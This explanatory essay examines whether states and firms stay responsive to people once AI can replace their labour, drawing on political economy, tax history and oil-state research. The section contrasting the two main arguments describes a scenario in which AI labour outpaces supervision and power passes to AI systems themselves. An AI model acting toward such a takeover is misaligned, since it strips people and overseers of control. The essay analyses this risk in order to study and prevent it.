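# Which Institutions Must Keep Needing People if Human Influence Is to Last

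## How being needed gives people power

Rulers and owners have always depended on the people below them. Governments need taxpayers to fund them, soldiers to defend them and officials to carry out their decisions. Firms need workers to make what they sell and customers to buy it. Any of these people can sometimes refuse or do the job badly, which has given those in charge a practical reason to take account of them. Historians and political scientists have long used this dependence to explain why some states began to educate their populations and extend the vote. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the subject because AI that does most human work could end the dependence. This raises the question of what would keep states and firms responsive to people if they could run without most of them.

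The power that comes from being needed is leverage, which is the ability to win concessions from someone by withholding what they need or threatening a consequence they want to avoid. Some institutions give the people inside them a lot of leverage. An institution is human-dependent if it stops working, or works much worse, when those people withdraw their cooperation. A conscript army is human-dependent in this sense, while an automated car park is not.

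Influence is the ability to change outcomes, while welfare is how well people live. A pensioner in a well-run autocracy may have an excellent hospital nearby but no say in whether it stays open, and a voter in a poor democracy may help to remove a government and still go hungry. Much of the disagreement about AI and power comes from people who consider only influence or only welfare, because a future in which machines make everyone rich could leave people with high welfare and almost no influence.

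### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe concerned a sudden event, in which an AI system seizes control or somebody uses one as a weapon. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss that nobody has to plan. Firms, ministries and private individuals each hand work to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply, and those who hold back lose out to those who don't. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state drains away as a side effect. The argument has six steps:

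1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this. (The authors call it "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually apply to AI systems.)
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken.
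4. The systems already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI would chase those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Economic power buys influence over regulation, for instance, which brings in more economic power.
6. If many systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end even to keep themselves alive.

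The argument depends mostly on its second step. People exercise explicit control when they vote, boycott a brand or go on strike. The other kind of control requires no deliberate attempt to influence anything. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the customer through farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas, nearly all of them working for their own reasons. The customer can pay for it because they do useful work too. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share, the part of national income that pays for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. So the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people, and it serves them tolerably well without anyone having voted for that.

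Governments also depend on people. They need taxes from people who earn, police and soldiers who come from the population and can refuse orders, and officials who use some judgement in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unplanned pressure these needs put on governments may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

That last observation also limits the evidence. If no society has ever lacked them, nobody has seen what happens when they disappear, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that live on oil. The third step is also open to challenge. A strike clearly loses its force once a machine can do the job, but it is much less obvious why a vote should, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter works. The paper argues that a government that needs its citizens less also loses less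 by ignoring them or rolling back their rights. It adds that politicians who rely on AI to tell them what to legislate, and even what the law is, would be making fewer of the decisions themselves. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about politics, and anyone who believes that constitutions and elections can hold up on their own will reject this step.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, this would move the problem somewhere else. People would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so the state would gain leverage over them and they would lose theirs over it.

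The authors again distinguish influence from welfare when they describe two versions of the outcome. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks, and good growth figures may hide the change. The authors compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects produce more art and reach more people than ever, but within states they do not control. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford. The authors offer some proposals for slowing disempowerment but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

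### The argument of *The Intelligence Curse*

In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), a series of online essays, Drago and Laine give two reasons why "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, bother with ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they affect whether those in charge stay in charge, through votes or credible threats. A government that wants more revenue builds schools and roads and keeps honest courts, because educated people with secure property produce more. Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry for a similar reason. The laundry isn't expected to raise much revenue, but it might stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

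Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of work that people do. Economists tend to model AI as a tool that makes workers more productive, like the plough or the steam engine. Drago and Laine think AGI would be more like oil. It takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and governments are likely to control it, and those that do collect rent, which is income from holding a scarce asset. A state that lives mainly on rent, called a rentier state, has less reason to invest in its people, and they predict the same of governments and firms that get most of their income from AI. The "intelligence curse" is their term for the loss of any incentive to invest in people once AI produces the income.

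Drago and Laine use this argument to show why customers' preference for humans may not keep jobs safe. They accept that most parents would rather have a human teacher, but argue that a government that will never tax the pupils' earnings has no financial reason to fund the school. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. They expect it to be worse than the oil curse, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and because oil runs out.

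Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions are slow to change, and they cite Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, as a country that resisted the pull of incentives. They argue partly from military history that incentives still shape societies in the long run. In a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*, they draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons and dominate everyone else. Iron later armed whole infantries, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Competition between states enforced the change each time, since a ruler who kept the older arrangement risked losing to a neighbour who had dropped it. We can't infer much from cases this old and broad about how quickly a modern constitution would give way, but they do show that technology has both concentrated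 and spread power, depending on how many people it made useful.

Drago and Laine also argue that power matters even to those who care only about welfare. Abundance might keep powerless people comfortable, but they would have no way to object if the comfort stopped, and Drago and Laine warn against trusting "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power."

### Where the two arguments part

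The clearest difference is over who ends up in control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, owners and officials stay in control, at least for a while, but no longer gain by investing in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues take that possibility seriously but add a stranger one, in which the owners lose control too. AI labour may run too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, in which case power passes to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss culture, which Drago and Laine mostly leave aside.

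Drago and Laine expect hardship early, as firms stop hiring and governments cut public spending, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence while incomes rise. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would pay for redistribution, because a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if governments do pay. Drago and Laine therefore hope to keep people economically useful and to spread control of AI widely.

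The claim about incentives is easier to test than the broader claim about AI systems gaining control. Researchers can compare governments that rely on rents with governments that don't, but no country has yet handed most of its decisions to machines.

### When dependence turns into leverage

Both arguments move rather quickly from the fact that rulers need people to the conclusion that people have power. But plantation owners in the Americas needed enslaved workers for nearly all of their income, and those workers had very little power.

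The power people get from being needed depends first on how hard it would be for a ruler or owner to get the same contribution without them. People can be easy to replace even when their contribution is vital. A hospital cannot stay open without cleaners, but it can usually find another cleaner within days. The engineers, by contrast, got their laundry done because few other people could do their work.

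People must also be able to withhold what they give. A worker with savings or another possible employer nearby can quit, but a serf legally tied to an estate cannot. An employee whose firm deducts income tax before paying wages has little chance to withhold the tax, however much the government needs it.

Acting together matters just as much. A regiment that refuses to march can change the course of a war in a way that a single deserter almost never can. Joint refusal takes trust, a way to communicate and usually someone willing to go first, which is why governments that fear it ban unions and read people's mail.

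Coercion cost is what it would cost a ruler or owner to force people to contribute, including guards, informers and the output lost because people work badly under threat. This cost is high for a modern state. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the political scientist Margaret Levi, point out that even tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance. For slaveholders, who had the law and armed patrols on their side, it was far below the value of the crop, so they could depend completely on the people they enslaved and still concede them almost nothing.

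Coercion has usually required people too. Rulers need overseers and police, which gives those workers leverage of their own. AI can do people's work, and by automating surveillance and weapons it can also make it easier to force or suppress whoever still does that work.

An illustration shows how the costs fit together. The numbers are not estimates of anything. Suppose that the people of a small kingdom provide work worth 100 a year to its ruler, that replacing them would cost 90, and that coercing them would cost 60. They threaten to stop unless the ruler grants concessions, which would cost the ruler some amount *x*. A ruler who agrees keeps 100 − *x*. One who replaces the people keeps 10, and one who coerces them keeps 40. Force is therefore the ruler's best alternative, and the ruler will agree only while 100 − *x* is at least 40. The people can extract at most about 60. More generally,

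*most that people can extract = the lowest of value, replacement cost and coercion cost.*

| Situation | Value of the work | Replacement cost | Coercion cost | Most that people can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Replacement becomes somewhat cheaper | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Replacement becomes very cheap | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| The same, and the work doubles in value | 200 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
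| Replacement is dear but force is cheap | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Replacement cost can fall from 90 to 60 without reducing what the people can demand, because force, at 60, was already the cheaper alternative. Below 60, every further fall reduces what they can demand by the same amount, so at 20 they can demand only 20. If real societies behave at all like this, a society could automate for years with no visible loss of popular influence and then lose a great deal of it quickly. The fourth row shows that higher productivity doesn't prevent this loss either. The last row roughly represents the slaveholder's position.

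These figures are upper limits. How much people actually get depends on how well they bargain and, above all, on whether they act together, because a ruler who can deal with them one at a time loses almost nothing by replacing any one of them.

People can also gain leverage by threatening to revolt, which works even if nobody needs them because it threatens direct harm instead of the loss of their contribution. If a revolt would mean an average loss of 50 for the ruler in the example, the ruler should be willing to give up to about 50 to prevent it, even with machines doing all the work. There is some evidence that rulers reason this way. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt pushed autocrats to build welfare states, including in most of the Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine doubt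 that this will help much against AI. They argue that a ruler can take the concessions back once the danger has passed, and that better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would reduce the danger itself. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about surveillance. Both objections are serious, though the one about drones applies only where governments have automated their security forces. The threat of revolt would still give people some leverage in a country that automated its offices and factories but relied on human police.

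### What AI can replace in late 2026

The cost of replacing people has fallen much further for some kinds of work than for others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest tests of public models and conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. The updated plot adds much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), shows exponential growth continuing where a computer can check the answer. Models are improving more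 slowly at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI's agents are also uneven on the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A long time horizon also does not mean that AI can do whole jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, which draws on years of context and involves dealing with other people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set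 the research priorities and decide whether to release a system.

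## Taxes: when rulers must bargain for revenue

Governments need money every year, and much of it comes from people who would rather keep it. Political scientists have long treated this as one of the origins of representative government. In the usual account, a ruler needs more money than existing sources bring in, most often because of a war, but the people who have it can hide it, move it or refuse to pay. Sending soldiers to collect it also costs money, and the soldiers may not know where to look. It can be cheaper to offer taxpayers something in return, such as dropping a policy they dislike or giving them a say over future taxes. If every war requires a new bargain, the meeting at which taxpayers agree to pay can turn into a parliament.

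The ruler's ignorance gives taxpayers some protection even without a parliament. *No Taxation without Administration* models a Crown that faces no constitutional limits but cannot see how rich its subjects are. When subjects revolt even though they will probably lose, they give the Crown credible evidence that it is asking for too much. As the Crown gets better at assessing wealth, it can raise taxes with less risk of provoking a revolt.

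### Who gets the better bargain

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, turned the usual account of how Western European parliaments arose into an economic model. In the model, a government that wants revenue will defer to taxpayers' views on policy if that makes them more willing to pay. They argue that taxpayers may get better terms the more easily they can move their assets. Merchants, for example, may get better terms than landowners because they can send their next ship to another port, while landowners cannot move their fields.

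A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why mobility counts. Suppose that a kingdom has two groups, farmers and merchants, each with wealth of 100, and that the king takes 10% of whatever wealth his collectors can find. The farmers want to keep foreign grain out, which is policy 0. The merchants want free trade, which is policy 1. The king can choose any point *x* in between, and each group puts more wealth out of his reach the further he moves from what it wants:

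*farmers' taxable wealth = 100 − a × x²*

*merchants' taxable wealth = 100 − b × (1 − x)²*

Here *a* is what the farmers would withdraw if the merchants got their way completely, and *b* is what the merchants would withdraw in the opposite case. A small move towards the merchants loses farm wealth at a rate of 2*ax* and recovers merchant wealth at a rate of 2*b*(1 − *x*). Revenue is highest where the two rates are equal, which gives

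*x = b ÷ (a + b)*.

So the king weights each group by what it could withdraw. If the farmers can hide 10 and the merchants can move 40, his best policy is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8.

| Policy | Farmers' taxable wealth | Merchants' taxable wealth | Revenue at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the farmers' choice) | 100 | 60 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 90 | 18.75 |
| 0.8 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 19.2 |
| 1 (the merchants' choice) | 90 | 100 | 19.0 |

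At 0.8 the two groups pay almost the same amount of tax, but the policy is four times as far from what the farmers want. If the farmers could hide nothing, the king would adopt free trade outright and collect 20, half of it from them. A real king would probably also tax the farmers at a higher rate.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) reaches a compatible conclusion using a model in which a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can accept it, leave, or protest at some further loss. Leaving can mean emigrating, moving money, working less or voting for somebody else. The government gains an extra *L* if the citizen stays loyal. The citizen gets *E* by leaving and 0 by accepting what the government did. In the model, the government gives way only if *L* is above 1, so that it needs the citizen more than it needs what it took, and *E* is above 0, so that the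 citizen really would leave.

Suppose that *L* is 3, *E* is 0.2 and protesting lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.3. If the government ignores the protest, the citizen leaves and the government gets 1. If it gives way, it gets 3, so it gives way and the citizen ends up with 0.7. Now let *E* fall to −0.2. The citizen will stay even if ignored, so the government can keep both what it took and the citizen's loyalty, worth 4 together. It concedes nothing, though it needs this citizen as much as before. If instead *E* stays at 0.2 but *L* drops to 0.5, perhaps because the government has found another source of income, the threat to leave no longer works either.

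A quiet population is therefore hard to interpret, because when citizens have nowhere to go, a government can depend on them for decades without anyone noticing. Most observers thought the East German government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until those citizens found a way to leave in 1989.

Most people today pay their taxes without bargaining. Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance: people pay because the state seems fair, because others pay too, and because they know the state can punish those who don't. Boucoyannis's *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015) treats this as the modern arrangement and argues that medieval taxation relied more on compulsion. Quasi-voluntary compliance gives taxpayers leverage as a group. If enough of them stop seeing the system as fair, evasion spreads and the government has to spend more on inspectors and courts.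 No single taxpayer has much influence, though a shopkeeper who deals in cash has more than most.

### England after 1688

Once rulers have the money, they may no longer have a reason to keep the bargain. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that seventeenth-century England eventually solved this problem by changing its constitution.

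The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, were always short of money. Crown lands brought in about half of their yearly revenue at first, but the Crown kept selling land to cover its deficits, which made later deficits harder to close. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the land, James I sold another quarter and Charles I sold the rest. In 1617 the Crown spent £486,000 and took in £450,000. It also demanded loans under threat. In 1604–5 it borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and at the end of 1609 it still owed £20,363. New customs duties almost made the Crown solvent in the 1630s, and solvency would have let Charles go on ruling without calling Parliament.

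After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented owners of wealth, who had good reason to refuse if the king wanted to cheat his creditors. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders had come to believe the government's promises. Part of the increase came from a greater need to borrow, since England was at war with France for most of those years. But the early Stuarts had also needed money badly, and they could not raise it on terms they would accept.

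North and Weingast explain why a king's wish to borrow again isn't enough to keep him honest. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about his credit ten years later. Kings also broke their word when somebody else could supply the money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. These lenders lost their protection because they had become easier to replace.

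The 1688 settlement constrained the Crown, but North and Weingast think a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties must still gain from keeping it after they have made it. England's government went on needing lenders and taxpayers, so we can't learn from its history whether the same limits would have held if that need had ended. Most English people also had no part in the bargain, since the Parliament that the Crown had to satisfy represented the wealthy.

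### Evidence from modern states

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found no support for the claim that people demand democracy when taxes take a larger share of their income. The data did support the claim that people demand it when taxes rise relative to the services they get from the government. This difference makes sense if taxpayers care about value for money. An autocrat can tax heavily and still avoid demands for representation by providing decent schools and hospitals. So a government's need for revenue may lead it to treat people better without giving them any more power.

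Governments that democratized in recent decades had often adopted modern taxes first. Autocracies copied the value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms collect at each stage of production, largely unchanged from richer democracies, with advice from international organizations. Kato and Tanaka (2019), in *Does taxation lose its role in contemporary democratisation?*, examined whether VAT still contributed to democratization in 143 developing countries between 1960 and 2007. They used entropy balancing, which reweights the comparison cases so that their measured characteristics resemble those of countries with VAT. They conclude that VAT played an important part in democratization. However, the method cannot account for unmeasured differences, and a government that adopts VAT may be opening up in other ways at the same time.

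How a government collects taxes may matter as much as how heavily it relies on them. The political scientist Mick Moore warns that even governments funded entirely by taxes will not necessarily become accountable or responsive. Public authorities in poor countries have some incentive to collect taxes by force, which can damage relations between state and society and make bad government worse.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Jonathan Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a property-tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors to neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. Where collectors called, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town-hall meeting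 or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Nearly nine in ten owners in these neighbourhoods still paid nothing, so the attempt to tax people seems to have been enough to make some of them participate more.

Laura Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared tax money with windfalls in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia. She led some people to see the district's budget as coming from their taxes and others to see it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against the incumbent. Information about how the district spent its money narrowed the gap, because people in the windfall group also cared about waste once they could see it. Lucy Martin used games in Uganda to isolate the feeling of loss. One player acted as a leader and divided a fund, which came either from a grant or from a tax on a second player's earnings.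 The second player could pay to punish an unfair division, and did so more readily when the fund came from the tax. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain the same amount.

All three experiments measure what people demand, but the bargaining theory also requires the government to give in, and people in Kananga did not win a parliament. The results do suggest that taxes make people watch those in power more closely. Paler's findings also suggest that open budgets and a decent press could lead people to do some of this where taxes don't.

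### Did parliaments come from bargaining at all?

Boucoyannis thinks the standard account reverses the history. She argues that England developed a strong Parliament because the Crown was already strong enough to make people come. Great nobles held their land from the king, and failing to appear at his court marked a man as a rebel. Kings ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities, so that nobody at home could reject the decision later. For these communities, representation was an obligation long before it was a right, and they had to cover the cost, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service.

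The order of events supports Boucoyannis. King John had extracted enormous sums before Magna Carta in 1215, but Parliament didn't take its full form until 1295. Levi had argued that England's monarchs made concessions because they were weaker than France's. Boucoyannis replies that French groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes, yet France as a whole never came to be governed through representation. She also doesn't count the American Revolution as a case of bargaining, because Britain's demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation led to war.

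On this view, the English Parliament lasted because the Crown taxed the most powerful people in the country. Nobles who had to pay had a reason to attend and, in time, to impose limits on the Crown. Where nobles escaped taxation, they had little interest in an assembly that dealt with taxes, and rulers could easily suppress it. Boucoyannis also cites evidence from eleven countries between 1660 and 1914 that governments limited by a parliament collected more tax than those without one. North and Weingast would expect the same result, because people hand over more money to a government they trust, so the finding doesn't show which theory is right.

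Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter later, when an existing parliament has to survive or admit new groups. This later stage is the relevant one for AI's effect on democracies, since they already have parliaments. But if her account is right, a legislature is in trouble when the state can no longer tax its most powerful members, even if everyone else still pays.

Michael Herb, another political scientist, raises a different objection, that taxation plays only a modest role in modern democratization. A twentieth-century dictator usually had a tax office and did not need to summon an assembly to raise money. The people who overthrew such rulers were often angry about prices, repression or a lost war. Ross found some effect of taxation, as did Kato and Tanaka, so Herb's point is mainly about its size. The smaller the effect, the less democracy would weaken if governments stopped depending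 on taxpayers, and the more its survival depends on its other supports.

### Who pays if wages shrink

Personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue in the average OECD country, according to the OECD's revenue statistics, and most of that comes out of wages. Taxes on goods and services provide most of the rest. If AI does more of the work, income tax and social security contributions are the sources at risk.

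Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate what a moderate amount of automation would do to European budgets. Their starting point is an accounting identity, with everything measured as a share of value added:

*deficit = public services − labour taxes − capital taxes − consumption taxes − everything else*

European countries mostly tax labour more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income moves from wages to profits. If a country taxed wages at 40% and profits at 20%, moving 5% of national income from wages to profits would reduce its tax revenue by 1% of national income.

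In their main scenario for the EU, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private market and by 2.5 points in public services. Automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20%. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit still rises by nearly 1% of value added if public services keep up with what people want. Almost all of this increase comes from the shift away from wages. Countries with a wider gap between labour and capital taxes fare worse, and the deficits of Slovakia and Greece grow by over three times as much as those of Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

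The result reverses if the government refuses to expand services. Holding them fixed in real terms lowers the deficit by 1.5% of value added, because the economy grows and the services don't. The deficit is therefore higher by nearly 2.5% of value added when the government provides the services people want than when it holds them fixed. Bastani and colleagues do not predict which course governments will take. Voters may insist on the services, and in a working democracy they have a good chance of getting them, but a government that could safely ignore voters would have a financial reason to refuse.

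In this mild scenario, everybody keeps a job, wages rise, and tax receipts grow, though more slowly than the economy. The state still needs its workers' money. But its budget deteriorates faster if foreigners own the machines. When foreign investors supply all the extra capital, the deficit rises even if the government freezes its services, because income paid abroad is not subject to the consumption tax and possibly not to the capital tax.

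Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what happens if machines can do virtually all valuable work. They expect the tax base to erode in two stages. In the first, wages fade but people still do most of the consuming. The most that a labour tax can raise then shrinks towards nothing. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give their formula for the ceiling, which in terms of the labour share *s* is

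*maximum labour-tax revenue as a share of GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)*,

where *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With *ε* at 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when labour receives 60% of income. It falls to 26% when labour receives 30%, and to under 10% when labour receives 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments rely on consumption taxes during this stage. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a tax on existing wealth, so it reaches spending whatever the source of the money. Ordinary people would still pay tax whenever they bought something. Whether this gives them any leverage depends on where their money comes from. If it comes mostly from the state, people who stop spending are withholding money that the state gave them.

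In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources and little of what they produce is sold to consumers, so consumption taxes fail as well. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxation at this stage as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow, as with a stock of fish. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. Such a tax could let society keep sharing in the output. But it gives the government a steady income to which the population contributes nothing, and the model does not explain why such a government would choose the tax that is best for people.

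### Taxing AI, and bargaining with its owners

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would be a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens at the point of sale. Only final consumers would pay it, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxes on final use in the first stage and would keep taxes on computing power itself for the second.

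A company could under-report its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud provider that runs the model to check the count. The provider would first test the reported count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on typical use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the system from within. People who run models on their own machines would be hard to reach, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Token counts also vary with the language and with the software that splits up the text, so the tax on the same sentence could differ.

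Bates and Lien's argument implies that a tax on use would weaken AI companies' bargaining power as well as raise revenue. The companies can shift their profits by moving software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which helps them bargain, but their customers are much harder to move. Threats to leave would therefore be less effective. The companies could still threaten to withdraw the service, which would worry a country with no comparable AI of its own. Irwin and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the governments of leading AI powers would veto such taxes.

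It is less clear whether a token tax would keep citizens politically engaged. Martin's games suggest that people respond when they feel money has been taken from them, and they could easily miss a surcharge that the company pays. But shops collect VAT in much the same way, and Kato and Tanaka still connect VAT with democratization. Irwin and colleagues worry that states relying on taxes from AI capital would lose interest in their citizens, and want the token tax passed before that happens. Passing the tax early could secure the revenue, but it would not by itself make the government need its citizens.

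If most revenue came through a few AI companies, those companies would be in a stronger position than ordinary taxpayers have ever been. Millions of taxpayers have to act together before a finance ministry notices, whereas a company that supplied a tenth of the budget could negotiate with the minister directly. The earlier two-group example roughly illustrates the effect on policy, with citizens in place of the farmers and AI companies in place of the merchants. Policy starts at 0.8, already close to what the companies want. If citizens' earnings shrink until they can withhold only 2 instead of 10, it moves to 40 ÷ 42, or about 0.95.

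The companies would also be easier to coerce than a scattered population, because data centres are too large to hide and a government can send police to one far more easily than it can search every home for undeclared income. Edward I's victims were rich, and they were useful to him until he could do without them. A government that could seize the machines and keep them running would have little reason to bargain with their owners. A government that depended on the owners' engineers, or on machines in another country, would have to be more careful.

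Even if the companies won concessions, other people might gain little. Companies with billions invested would want secure property, predictable courts and limits on confiscation, which is roughly what wealthy Englishmen got after 1688. Some of those protections would help everyone, but the companies would have no obvious reason to ask for wider voting rights or better schools. Boucoyannis's history is slightly more hopeful, since powerful people who have to pay taxes have a reason to care about the assembly that sets them. A legislature that taxed AI companies heavily might at least keep making important decisions, and voters would still choose its members.

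A government could also avoid bargaining with the companies by owning a large part of the industry. Korinek and Lockwood include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, among the ways to share the returns from AI. If such a fund grew large enough to pay for the government, it would free ministers from the demands of both the companies and taxpayers, much as oil revenue can.

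## Oil states: what governments do when revenue does not come from citizens

Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. These governments have still needed soldiers, clerks and workers, but they have needed taxpayers much less. They are the best available evidence of what a government does when it depends much less on its citizens for revenue.

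*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy with giving the term "rentier state" its current meaning. In 1970 Mahdavy, who wrote mainly about Iran, applied it to states that receive large rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Hazem Beblawi, who edited a book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, made the definition stricter in 1987. In his version, the money comes from abroad and goes directly to the government, and only a few people help produce it, while everyone else spends it or helps distribute it. Oil and copper fit this description, but coffee doesn't, because growing it takes many workers and the export earnings usually go to private sellers.

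### How oil money might protect a ruler

A ruler with enough oil money does not need to tax people's incomes, and people who pay no tax have one less reason to demand a say in government. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had traditionally influenced them. Jordan relied partly on foreign aid and on money sent home by Jordanians abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. But John Waterbury, another Middle East specialist, argued that heavy taxation in the region had often provoked revolts and hardly ever led to demands for democracy. If he is right, ending taxes did little to protect these rulers from such demands.

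Oil money can also buy consent, through government jobs, subsidies and favours. Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s seems to have helped its ruling party stay in power. Some scholars add that the same spending prevents people from organizing, because a government that funds business associations and charities leaves little room for independent ones. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments did this deliberately in the 1970s. Ruth First saw no consistent policy in Libya, and thought that the state's own businesses had crowded out private ones.

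Some oil states also spend their revenue on armed force. Iran spent much of its oil income on the military before the revolution of 1979, and the Republic of Congo used a boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a presidential guard. The shah fell anyway, so this spending evidently did not guarantee obedience.

Ross also considers an explanation that has more to do with the economy than the ruler. Economic growth usually educates people and moves them into skilled jobs, where employers find them harder to replace, but growth from oil may do neither.

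### The statistical dispute

Ross tested the link between oil and autocracy using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and examined whether fuel exports as a share of GDP helped to predict the score five years later. His model also accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been at the start. Greater reliance on oil predicted a lower score. The loss was about 1.5 points for a country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria was in 1995. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not, as we would expect from Beblawi's definition.

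The effect was much stronger in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. If average income there was $800 before the discovery, his model predicts that its democracy score will fall by 0.93 points over five years. If it was $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16, partly because the oil also raises incomes, and richer countries tend to be more democratic.

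To find out how oil had this effect, Ross added a measure of each mechanism to the model and checked how much the effect of oil shrank. It shrank by 17% when he added the share of revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods, by 7% when he added government consumption, and by 6% when he added military spending. Most of the effect remained unexplained each time. The measures are crude, so the mechanisms may matter more than the percentages suggest, but Ross's results do not establish that the lack of taxation is the main reason oil states are undemocratic.

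Ross's estimates also depend heavily on comparisons between countries, and oil countries differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there. Researchers often handle this with fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline so that the estimate comes from changes within countries over time. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant. Hardly anything else was either, possibly because 27 years was too short for the method to detect slow political change.

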